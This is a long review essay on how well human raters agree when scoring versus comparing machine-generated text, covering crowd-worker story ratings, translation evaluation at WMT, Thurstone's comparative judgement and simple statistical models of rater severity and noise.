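In the 2019 relative task, raters saw a human text beside the machine's text and had to choose between them. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested the effect of showing both texts together without asking raters to choose. They used short stories written for 200 prompts, either by Reddit users or by GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards. Three crowd workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Some workers saw one story at a time. Others saw both stories for a prompt but still scored each one, so their task was also absolute.

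Average scores were more sensible when workers saw both stories. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them 3.82 for coherence, close to the averages that three other groups gave the human stories (3.92 to 4.11). Workers who saw the two side by side gave GPT-2 3.39 and the humans 3.83. The gap in relevance was even wider (2.70 and 3.49), and likability scores also differed. Grammar scores were almost the same (3.82 and 3.83), but GPT-2's grammar was generally good, and English teachers also scored it about level with the human writers'.

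Agreement didn't improve. Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-2's stories was slightly lower on all four qualities when a human story appeared alongside:

| Quality | GPT-2's story alone | Beside a human story |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Coherence | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Likability | 0.02 | −0.04 |

These drops in alpha are too small to mean much, and it was already close to zero. Karpinska and colleagues also calculated alpha separately for the human and GPT-2 stories, so the wider gap between the two kinds of story couldn't raise it, as it might have if they had pooled all the stories. Still, there is no sign that showing crowd workers a human text is enough to make them agree. The workers didn't rate naturalness, and grammar, the closest quality they did rate, showed no benefit of either kind.

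A side experiment in the same study gives reason for caution about any comparison between tasks with different raters. Karpinska and colleagues had the same human stories scored on three days, with the same pay and entry requirements but new workers each time. Alpha for grammar was 0.21 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.18 on the third. Agreement on the same task therefore varied by more than many of the gains that researchers attribute to a new task. Intraclass correlations aren't on the same scale as alpha, but a gain of 0.15 between two groups of three crowd workers deserves some suspicion.

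Three English teachers in the study also scored the two kinds of story, a week apart, and still rated GPT-2's much lower for coherence and relevance. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, but most of the crowd workers rated only one or two.

### Choosing a translation or marking its errors

Yixiao Song and colleagues avoided the problem of different raters in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, published in 2025. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways:

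- They saw one translation and marked every error with its type and severity, from which the researchers calculated a score. This is the standard MQM method (Multidimensional Quality Metrics).
- They saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both.
- They saw two translations side by side and said which was better, or much better, or that they were about the same. They marked no errors.

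The researchers then converted every result into better, worse or tied, so that all three methods had the same labels. Some of the translations came from GPT-4, so this is also one of the few studies in which the same people did both tasks on text from a large language model. Raters judged overall translation quality, which includes accuracy as well as fluency.

Krippendorff's alpha was low in all three set-ups:

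| Languages | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Choosing the better translation raised alpha by only 0.020 and 0.006 in the two language pairs, compared with marking errors one text at a time. Marking errors side by side raised it by 0.033 and 0.125, and only the second gain, in English to German, was sizeable. In the first section's terms, showing raters a second text increased agreement more than changing the form of the answer did. When raters saw both texts, alpha was lower in both language pairs if they simply chose the better one than if they marked errors.

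The small advantage of choosing between translations may not be real. Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side method significantly increased agreement among these experts. They also collected the one-at-a-time judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, and they left out the Chinese-to-English segments marked by one translator whose annotations were unusual. Two translations tied in only about 7% of cases when compared by error score, against 16% to 19% of direct choices. Error scores are so fine-grained that a single extra comma error could turn a tie into a win.

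Seeing both texts together made each translator more consistent. When two translations of a sentence contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it in the same place in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Translators who saw them side by side did so 68% and 79% of the time. Fluency errors made up a larger share of errors in English to German, where alpha rose most, but there is no alpha for fluency errors alone, so this can't settle the question about naturalness.

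Other studies from 2026 don't settle it either. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare translations into Chinese, some of them by GPT-4o, on separate criteria, with ties allowed. Fleiss' kappa for fluency, which they defined to include naturalness, was 0.66 for translations from English and 0.76 for those from Russian. They believe agreement was high because comparing is simpler than scoring, but nobody scored the translations, so this explanation is untested. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants did both tasks and agreed more in direct comparisons than in comparisons derived from their own ratings, but they were judging pictures with captions, not the naturalness of prose.

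For overall quality, the kappas in *FiRE* were 0.66 and 0.75, while alpha for the same kind of choice in Song's study was about 0.24. Both studies had three raters per pair, used three labels and took source texts from the same 2023 translation contest. But Gao and colleagues ran several pilot rounds to train their annotators and refine the guidelines, and their systems ranged from a fairly weak one to GPT-4o, whereas Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. The languages also differed, so we can't say how much each factor contributed. Still, the gap between these two relative tasks is larger than any gap between a relative and an absolute task described so far, so we can't infer much about how well raters agreed from the fact that a study used comparisons.

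### From ranking to scores in the translation contests

The annual contests at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have switched between absolute and relative ratings over twenty years. In 2006, raters scored fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. The organisers switched to ranking in 2007 to get better agreement, and for years raters ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst. Direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation from 0 to 100, was introduced in 2016 and replaced ranking in 2017.

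So the field's largest human evaluation adopted comparison to raise agreement and then dropped it. Ranking has practical drawbacks unrelated to agreement. A rater can't easily rank a dozen whole documents, and if each rater ranks only a few, a system that happens to be compared with the strongest ones looks worse than it is. Song and colleagues note that direct assessment was reliable when each translation received at least 15 judgements, but that as systems improved it sometimes placed good human translations below machine output. The contests began using MQM in 2021, followed by a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark minor and major errors and then give a score from 0 to 100.

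WMT (2026) announced "contrastive human evaluation" as one of its largest changes for 2026. Raters see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each and give each a score. This is still an absolute task because raters don't have to choose a winner, even though they can compare the texts. *In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine-made reference translations, gives an idea of the scale, reporting over 102,000 annotated items and 561,000 marked errors across 48 systems.

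Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the new layout on English-to-Japanese translations from ten sources, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3 and a human professional. Professional translators worked with one, two, three and four translations on the screen, using different documents for each layout. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by these average amounts:

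| Translations on screen | Difference between raters | Time per segment |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.0 points | 77.8 seconds |
| Two | 19.0 points | 55.4 seconds |
| Three | 17.0 points | 53.7 seconds |
| Four | 19.0 points | 59.3 seconds |

The margins of error are about one point, so three translations clearly reduced disagreement, while the improvement with two or four is doubtful. There is no obvious reason for three to be much better than both two and four, so some of its advantage may be luck.

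Disagreement measured in points isn't corrected for chance, and it shrinks if raters use less of the scale. The systems' average scores ranged from 58.0 to 80.4 when raters saw one translation at a time, and from 64.5 to 83.2 when they saw three. This range narrowed by 17% and disagreement between raters fell by 15%, so raters agreed no better relative to the differences between systems. Zouhar and colleagues report that the overall distribution of scores stayed the same, which counts against this interpretation, but a chance-corrected coefficient would have been more convincing. The time saving is clear, because raters read the source text once for several translations.

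They also found that better instructions could reduce the difference between raters almost as much as showing more translations at once. In a smaller experiment, raters still saw one translation at a time but got clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a scale with a description for each range of scores. The difference between raters fell by 2.5 points, from 15.9 to 13.4, compared with a drop of 3.0 points for the best contrastive layout.

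### Results by quality

The table lists fluency and naturalness first, then the other qualities. "Comparing" includes set-ups in which raters saw texts together but still scored each one.

| Study | Quality judged | Coefficient | Agreement when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belz and Kow, Wikipedia openings | Fluency | Kendall's W | Slightly lower |
| Belz and Kow, wind forecasts | Readability | Kendall's W | About the same |
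| Belz and Kow, picture descriptions | Fluency | Kendall's W | About the same, allowing for the number of raters |
| *RankME*, separate questions | Naturalness | Intraclass correlation | Much higher, about half of it from ranking |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Grammar | Krippendorff's alpha | About the same |
| Belz and Kow, all three experiments | Clarity or adequacy | Kendall's W | Higher |
| *RankME*, separate questions | Overall quality | Intraclass correlation | Higher |
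| *RankME*, separate questions | Informativeness | Intraclass correlation | About the same |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Coherence, relevance, likability | Krippendorff's alpha | No higher |
| Song and colleagues, choice | Translation quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Barely higher |
| Song and colleagues, errors side by side | Translation quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Higher, chiefly in English to German |
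| Zouhar and colleagues, three translations | Translation quality | Average difference in points | Higher, but not corrected for chance |

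## Why would comparing texts raise agreement, and when would it not?

Comparing two texts should raise agreement because raters don't have to decide what deserves a 3 and what deserves a 4, so two raters who would score the texts differently can still make the same choice. But researchers often pair texts that are much more alike than two texts picked at random, which should lower agreement.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

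The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as good handwriting. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), he pointed out that several hundred judges won't all see the same value in one specimen, and he drew their impressions as a bell curve. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from the same year, relates two such curves to the choices people make:

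S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two specimens, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely impressions of each one vary. x₁₂ comes from the share of judgements that favour the first specimen, and is 0 if half of them do and 1 if 84% do. r is the correlation between the impressions of the two specimens in the same comparison.

Thurstone used the equation to calculate the distance between two specimens from how often people prefer one to the other. It also gives the agreement to expect at a given distance. The table assumes that both spreads are 1, that r is 0, and that raters choose independently. If p is the share of raters who prefer the better text and the labels are "left" and "right", κ is (2p − 1)².

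| Gap between the texts | Raters who prefer the better text | Pairs of raters who agree | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 51% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 76% | 64% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 0.93 |

The raters are equally careful in every row, and only the texts differ. Thurstone noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) that choices split almost evenly when two specimens differ little. As the difference shrinks, κ falls even faster than the share of choices does, because it depends on the square of the departure from an even split. The 2019 kappas of 0.741 for ARAE and 0.259 for DAR are about what gaps of 2 and 1 would produce if every pair for a system had the same gap.

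The equation covers only comparisons, so it can't show whether raters agree more when comparing than when scoring, but r, the correlation between a rater's impressions of the two texts, suggests why they might. A strict rater thinks less of both texts, and a shift shared by both impressions cancels out when the rater compares them. With a gap of 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises κ from 0.27 to 0.47.

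### Scoring may be a kind of comparison too

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) argues that people judge even a single item relative to what they have just seen or heard. The evidence comes from experiments in which people label tones, line lengths and other simple stimuli by size, for example calling the quietest tone 1 and the loudest 10.

People can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the set, but they often mislabel the same tones in a larger set. Moving the tones further apart hardly helps. In one experiment, widening the range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz made almost no difference, although it should have helped people who remembered the pitch of each tone.

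According to Stewart and colleagues, people have no lasting record of absolute magnitudes, so they judge how far the current item is from the previous one and add that difference to what they were told about it. This account fits a common pattern of errors, in which answers are too close to the previous item and slightly too far from the items before that.

If text raters do something similar, the score for ARAE's Tempe sentence depends on what the rater read before it. It might get a 3 right after a good human review and a 2 after CAAE's "staff on business". Raters often see texts in different orders, so they would compare the same sentence with different texts, and their disagreement would look like carelessness. In a relative task, all raters have the same comparison text on the screen. A threshold wouldn't remove the problem. Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong effects of preceding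 items when people only had to sort each item into a category, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*.

Applying this to text is an inference, because sentences differ in many respects and the tones differed in only one. People in the labelling experiments also usually learned the right answer after each tone, but nobody can give a naturalness rater the right answer.

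Psychologists also dispute the explanation. S. Brown, Marley and Lacouture, in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), object that the theory predicts people's answers but not how long they take. They also found that people became more accurate after a large jump between items, which they thought the theory could predict only by getting other results wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the theory does predict this effect when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two more experiments and concludes against the theory. The influence of earlier items, which is what matters for agreement between raters, is better established than its explanation, since Stewart and colleagues knew of no experiment of this type without a strong influence.

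### A simple model of severity and noise

A small model shows when cancelling rater severity is worth the cost of comparing similar texts. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a rater's score for a text is the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the text + severity of the rater + noise

Quality has a variance of 1, severity 0.5 and noise 1. Two raters who score the same text share only its quality, which makes up 1 of the total variance of 2.5. Their scores therefore have a correlation, ρ, of 0.40. If scores follow bell curves and half of them count as "natural", two raters give the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Chance agreement is 0.5, so

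κ = (2/π) arcsin ρ

and scoring gives a κ of 0.26.

In a comparison, the rater subtracts one impression from the other. The rater's severity is the same in both impressions, so it cancels out. For two texts picked at random, the difference in quality has a variance of 2, as does the difference in noise, so ρ is now 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50 and κ is 0.33.

Texts usually aren't paired at random, though. Two rewrites of the same complaint will both tend to be good if the complaint is easy to rewrite. Suppose the qualities of paired texts correlate at 0.6. The variance of the difference in quality shrinks to 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, but the noise is as large as before. ρ falls to 0.8/2.8 = 0.29 and κ to 0.18, so raters agree less than they do when scoring.

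| Task | ρ between raters | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring single texts | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Comparing random texts | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Comparing texts with qualities correlated at 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Comparing texts with qualities correlated at 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Comparing texts with qualities correlated at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In general, comparing gives a higher κ than scoring only if

correlation between the paired qualities < severity / (severity + noise)

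with severity and noise measured as variances. Here the limit is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If all raters were equally severe, the limit would be zero, and comparing random texts would give exactly the same κ as scoring them.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Severity adds the same amount to every score that a rater gives. A rater who is strict about typos but generous about clichés doesn't fit.
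- Many raters share the work, so severity makes two scores for the same text differ much as noise does.
- Noise is independent and equally large in both tasks.
- Half of the scores fall on each side of the threshold, and nobody can choose a tie.
- Neither text in a pair is better on average.

The assumption about noise is the most doubtful, because seeing two texts together may give a rater a more precise impression of each. In Song's study, professional translators marked an error shared by two translations far more consistently when both were on the screen. If comparing reduced the noise in each impression from 1 to less than 0.6, it would produce more agreement than scoring even with a correlation of 0.6. Scoring would also have more noise than comparing if raters judge each text against those they have just read, as Stewart and colleagues argue.

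Differences in severity may account for less of the variation in scores than the 20% assumed in the model. In one of Belz and Kow's experiments, differences between raters accounted for only about 12% of the variation in fluency scores. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's W, is unaffected by severity in both tasks, so the model predicts no gain in agreement from comparing texts. This prediction held for fluency but not for clarity.

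The assumption about averages fails when one system is bad. Suppose the human texts are, on average, two standard deviations of quality better than a system's outputs. With random pairs, κ rises from 0.33 to 0.62 if the researcher labels the choices "left" and "right", because most pairs are easy. If the labels are "human" and "machine", chance agreement rises too, and κ falls to 0.28.

Preferences derived from one rater's scores also cancel that rater's severity, so in the model they have the same κ as direct choices. The small gap that remained for the paintings in PPAINT could therefore come from a real reduction in noise, as well as from the coarse scale and the fixed order of the tasks.

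### Do people agree less about close pairs?

Thurstone's equation and the model both predict less agreement when the texts in a pair are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long reports. Six AI systems answered research questions, mostly by searching for and citing papers. Two experts ranked each set of three reports by overall quality, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs. The table shows how often the two experts gave a pair the same label (one report, the other, or a tie).

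| Systems included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two closest | 55.3% |
| The three closest | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The three most distinct | 64.1% |
| The two most distinct | 73.1% |

Agreement was 17.8 percentage points higher for the two most distinct systems than for the two closest, which fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. The study had 600 pairs of reports, or about 40 for each pair of systems if the researchers sampled evenly. With so few, the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so chance could explain it. The researchers also used the experts' own final ranking to measure how distinct the systems were, and two systems are more likely to end up far apart in that ranking if the experts happened to agree about them. The percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, and they concern the quality of whole reports, not naturalness.

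Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when only one expert called a tie. They report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% when such cases get half credit. But half credit could add at most 22.5 points, half of the 45% of pairs counted as disagreements, so these cases probably got full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, and in another 28% only one of them called a tie. Most of the disagreement would then be about small differences, as Thurstone's equation would suggest.

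Some of the disagreement came from differences in taste. One expert's rankings followed their own judgements of a report's relevance and completeness, while another gave more weight to citations and relevance. The model treats such differences as noise. Comparing texts can't cancel them, because they don't shift the ratings of both texts in the same direction.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had four people read 60 difficult pairs of survey answers and judge which answer in each pair showed more fear or worry about immigration. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.413. This is weak support for the prediction, because the answers in a pair weren't necessarily close. Licht and colleagues picked pairs that a language model's scores and a ranking from earlier human comparisons had put in opposite orders. In one pair, the writer of the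 first answer is "afraid of who might be getting into this country", and the writer of the second demands that English remain the main language. The earlier ranking had the second as the more fearful, which looks like a plain mistake. When the new annotators' combined judgement favoured one answer, it almost always matched the language model's order. The study also had no easy pairs for comparison, so it can't show how much difficulty lowered agreement.

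*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports a more direct but very small test, in which eight people judged how well captions matched images. They compared captions of different images in one task and captions of the same image in another, which is close to comparing two outputs from the same source. They also scored ten captions separately, and the researchers turned those scores into induced preferences. Earlier ratings on a five-point scale show how far apart the captions were.

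| Task | Average gap in earlier ratings | Average Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing captions for different images | 2.57 | 0.85 |
| Comparing captions for the same image | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Induced preferences from scores | 1.39 | 0.69 |

(The gap of 1.39 is the average over all pairs of the ten scored captions. The researchers then left out each rater's tied pairs.)

As predicted, people agreed less about captions for the same image (0.78) than about captions for different images (0.85). But each comparison task had only ten questions, and the whole difference comes from two extra dissenting votes. One person disagreed with everyone else twice when the images were different, and four people did so once each when the image was the same. Two of those four votes were on pairs with a gap of 0.6 or less, where we would expect them, but another was on the pair with the widest gap.

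Even with the same image, κ was higher for direct comparisons than for induced preferences. Severity can't explain that, since induced preferences cancel it too, and the gaps were similar. Perhaps people judge more precisely when they see both captions together. However, the pairs were different, and one or two votes could change the order.

No study here shows the model's result that raters agree less when comparing texts than when scoring them if the texts are too close in quality. In DAR, κ was slightly higher for relative ratings than for absolute ones. Song's translators, who compared systems of similar quality, agreed almost no more when choosing between texts than when scoring them.

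### When every text reads well

The model can also show what happens as systems improve. Suppose all the texts are good and vary little in quality, with a variance of 0.1 instead of 1. Raters are as severe and noisy as before, and 90% of their scores now count as natural. The researcher labels choices by side.

| Texts | Task | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied quality | Scoring | 0.63 | 0.26 |
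| Varied quality | Comparing random texts | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All good | Scoring | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| All good | Comparing random texts | 0.53 | 0.06 |

κ drops to almost nothing in both tasks, for different reasons. In the relative task, raters have no good reason to prefer either text, so their choices are close to coin flips and observed agreement falls towards 0.50. In the absolute task, nearly every text counts as natural, so this is the kappa paradox again: raters agree more often than before, but chance agreement is 0.82. A researcher who reported only percentages would conclude that scoring was much more reliable than comparing.

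Allowing ties makes the relative task more like the absolute one. If raters call most pairs equal, "tie" becomes the most common label, and observed agreement can be high while κ stays low. Raters may also differ in how large a difference between two texts must be before they prefer one, and comparing texts doesn't cancel this new form of severity.

### Can readers still tell human text from machine text?

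Readers' guesses about whether a person or a machine wrote a text give some idea of how different the two kinds of text are. Clark and colleagues collected such guesses for stories, news articles and recipes in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). Each of 780 crowd workers read five texts, some by people and some by either GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3, and rated each from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

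Workers correctly judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from GPT-3. Agreement among workers in the GPT-3 groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.00 and 0.05, depending on the type of text. These workers answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although only half of the texts were written by humans.

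The workers' explanations help explain the lack of agreement. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others took them as a sign of a machine. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from formality and clarity. Showing them a second text for comparison wouldn't resolve these differences in interpretation.

Brief training hardly helped. The most effective version gave new workers three practice texts with the answers explained, and it raised accuracy to 55%. In another version, workers practised on pairs of texts, one human and one machine, that began from the same prompt. Their accuracy was 53% and alpha was 0.06 to 0.08. The test still used single texts, so the experiment doesn't show how well workers would have done in a relative task.

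GPT-3 is now very old, and results since then are mixed. The annotators who judged the stitched-together stories in 2025 agreed slightly less than chance would predict about whether a person or an AI had written them. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, report much higher agreement for Hindi. Their machine texts came from eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and the small Indian model Sarvam-1 to GPT-5. Four native speakers judged 800 texts, one at a time. Two were computer science students with experience of Hindi language research, and the other two specialized in Hindi linguistics.

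| Quality | Possible answers | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3 | 0.719 | 0.769 |
| Human or machine origin | 2 | 0.543 | 0.671 |
| Coherence | 2 | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| Factual accuracy | 5 | 0.543 | 0.776 |

Annotators who scored only single texts reached a κ of 0.719 for fluency, which is higher than the 2019 average of 0.526 for naturalness in the relative task. An absolute task can evidently produce good agreement with the right raters and texts.

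With two possible answers and four judgements on each of 800 texts, κ and alpha should be almost identical. They differ by 0.128 for origin and 0.079 for coherence, so at least one of the two columns must contain an error or be based on different data.

The texts may also have been unusually easy to tell apart. The human texts in the collection averaged 29 words, while the averages for the eight models ranged from 115 to 773, so an annotator could have guessed the origin from length alone. About 42% of the collection consists of machine texts that the researchers altered, for example by adding misspellings or stray spaces. If the 800 texts were a random sample of the collection, many of them had visible errors, and agreement on fluency would be high for the same reason that agreement on ARAE was high in 2019.

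Crowd workers in 2021 and trained Hindi speakers in 2026 read different texts in different languages, so we can't tell whether expertise caused the rise in agreement.

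## Does higher agreement mean better judgements?

Higher agreement does not necessarily mean better judgements. It suggests that the ratings are reliable, meaning that other raters would probably give the same answers. Judgements are valid only if they reflect the quality the researcher wants to measure, and raters can agree and all be wrong. If three raters call "the girls up front incompetent" unnatural because the verb is missing, they agree perfectly, but they are wrong by the definition in the 2019 style transfer study, because a person wrote the sentence.

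Agreement can rise while judgements get worse, as a small change to the earlier model of rater severity and noise shows. In that model, quality had a variance of 1, and severity and noise together had a variance of 1.5. Suppose all raters also like long texts to the same degree, length is unrelated to quality, and this shared taste adds a variance of 1 to the scores.

| Raters | κ | Correlation with quality, one rater | Correlation with quality, average of many raters |
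|---|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Shared liking for length | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Hiring more raters averages out their individual differences but not the bias they share. A researcher who looked only at κ would prefer the biased raters. Detecting the bias requires an outside standard, so Mir and colleagues also compared their raters with classifiers.

### Disagreement between good readers

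Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argue in *Agreement is overrated* that researchers shouldn't expect high agreement about language. They reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from NLG conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported agreement, and Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 in the five that used it. Krippendorff's rule rejects anything below 0.67, so researchers who followed it would have to discard most of these evaluations. Amidei and colleagues argue that the rule suits tasks with right answers, such as labelling parts of speech, but not judgements of fluency, because readers with different education, background knowledge and ideas about language can hold different and equally valid opinions.

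A year earlier, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, had warned that trying too hard to reduce disagreement could reward text that is less like human language. This might happen with naturalness if raters had to reject any sentence with a grammatical error. κ would probably rise, but a system that writes like real Yelp reviewers would score lower than one that writes like a manual.

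They recommend reporting a correlation alongside kappa. In one dataset, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but a correlation called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, it was usually because one was consistently more generous than another. Gamma uses only pairs of texts to which both raters gave different scores:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

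C is the number of pairs that the two raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A gamma of 0.98 means that they ordered 99% of these pairs the same way.

Gamma is closely related to the relative task. If a researcher turns two raters' scores into induced preferences, drops every pair that either rater tied, and labels the remaining choices "left" and "right" in equal numbers, κ for those choices equals gamma. Raters with a low κ on their original scores but a high gamma might therefore agree well if they compared the texts directly.

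However, dropping the ties can make gamma greatly overstate agreement. In a pilot study by Amidei and colleagues, native speakers judged the fluency of ten questions on a two-point scale. The raters' gamma was 1, although their κ was below 0.4. If a strict rater accepts one of ten questions, and a lenient rater accepts that one and eight others, gamma is 1 but κ is −0.60. Gamma is calculated here from only one of the 45 pairs of questions.

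Krippendorff objects to using correlation to measure agreement because it shows whether one rater's scores predict another's, while agreement requires the scores to be the same. Ranking two systems may only require raters to order them the same way, but claiming that a system is "almost perfectly fluent" requires raters to mean the same thing by a 5.

Disagreement between raters makes systems harder to compare, whether it comes from differences in taste or from inattention. Suppose two systems differ by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the scores for each have a standard deviation of 1. A study needs about 390 independent scores per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the variance comes from disagreement between raters, removing it would reduce the number needed to about 200.

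Researchers also can't assume that disagreement comes from differences in taste. The 2018 *RankME* study argued against blaming unreliable ratings on individual preferences, because changing the task had made ratings more reliable. Amidei and colleagues suggest having the same people rate the same texts again later. A rater with an unusual but settled opinion should repeat it, while a careless rater probably won't.

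The debate has since extended beyond generated text. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and argues that it affects even tasks that seem objective.

### Lawyers and three levels of quality

One way to test validity is to make texts whose order of quality is known in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a checklist for a stock purchase. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the texts. For each task, a lawyer read one text from each level and either compared the three in pairs or scored each with a rubric.

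Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria. Some criteria awarded points and others deducted them for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers scored texts criterion by criterion and never gave an overall rating from 1 to 5, so a poor result for rubrics doesn't show that a simple naturalness scale would do as badly.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
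|---|---|---|
| Average Spearman correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Comparisons did better on both measures, by 0.494 to 1.021 for the correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for single judgements (95% intervals). The correlations differ so much because Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task before calculating them. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each of them independently had a 67% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order, compared with 57% for the average rubric scores.

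More lawyers might not have fixed the rubrics, because the criteria barely separated the quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and good texts one criterion at a time, the two received equal points in 76% of comparisons. The excellent text scored higher in 13% and lower in 11%.

Agreement would have been a poor guide to these results. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels chose the same one only 55.3% of the time, which is a κ of about 0.11 if chance agreement is 50%. That is very low by most standards, yet the lawyers' combined choices recovered nearly the whole intended order. Agreement on rubric scores was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because lawyers who compared texts usually saw different versions of them, while the rubric figure comes from texts that several lawyers had scored. Even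 so, the rubric scores were almost useless for telling the levels apart, despite moderate agreement.

All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tried also matched the intended order more often when comparing texts than when scoring them with rubrics. With GPT-5.4, excellent texts earned more points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more in deductions (3.0 against 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower.

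### Length and the intended order

In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the text from the higher level was also longer. Excellent texts were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Length could have swayed the lawyers, but they didn't simply pick the longer text every time, or they would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of cases instead of 66.9%.

To find out, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. This time Claude had rewritten the weaker text to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple model separates the part of its advantage that goes with length, L, from the rest, Q:

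win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%. Under the model, the excellent text would win 57.0% of the time if neither text had an advantage in length. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics in the main study. However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the rubric scores may have benefited from length too.

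Yang and colleagues don't call the whole 66% a bias. A longer legal memo may cover more of the issues, and the rewritten texts may have improved as they grew. But the results by experience give reason to doubt that the intended order reflected legal quality alone. Lawyers with three years' experience or less matched that order in 74.6% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more matched it in 55.7%. If quality alone determined the order, we would expect senior lawyers to match it at least as often as junior ones. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, but the junior group had only three lawyers and the senior group seven.

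### Do a score and a choice measure the same thing?

In the 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, people's scores and direct choices sometimes favoured opposite answers. To see how this affects comparisons between systems, the researchers trained one model to predict GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another to predict its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points the selection added to Alpaca's win rate.

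| How people judged the answers | Selected by the model trained on scores | Selected by the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Scores | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each kind of evaluation favours the system trained on the same kind of feedback. The second row only weakly supports this, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is negligible. Even the first row's 5.9-point difference is only about as large as its margin of error, if we treat the two sets of judgements as independent. Still, a researcher could report a clear winner or a tie depending on the choice of task.

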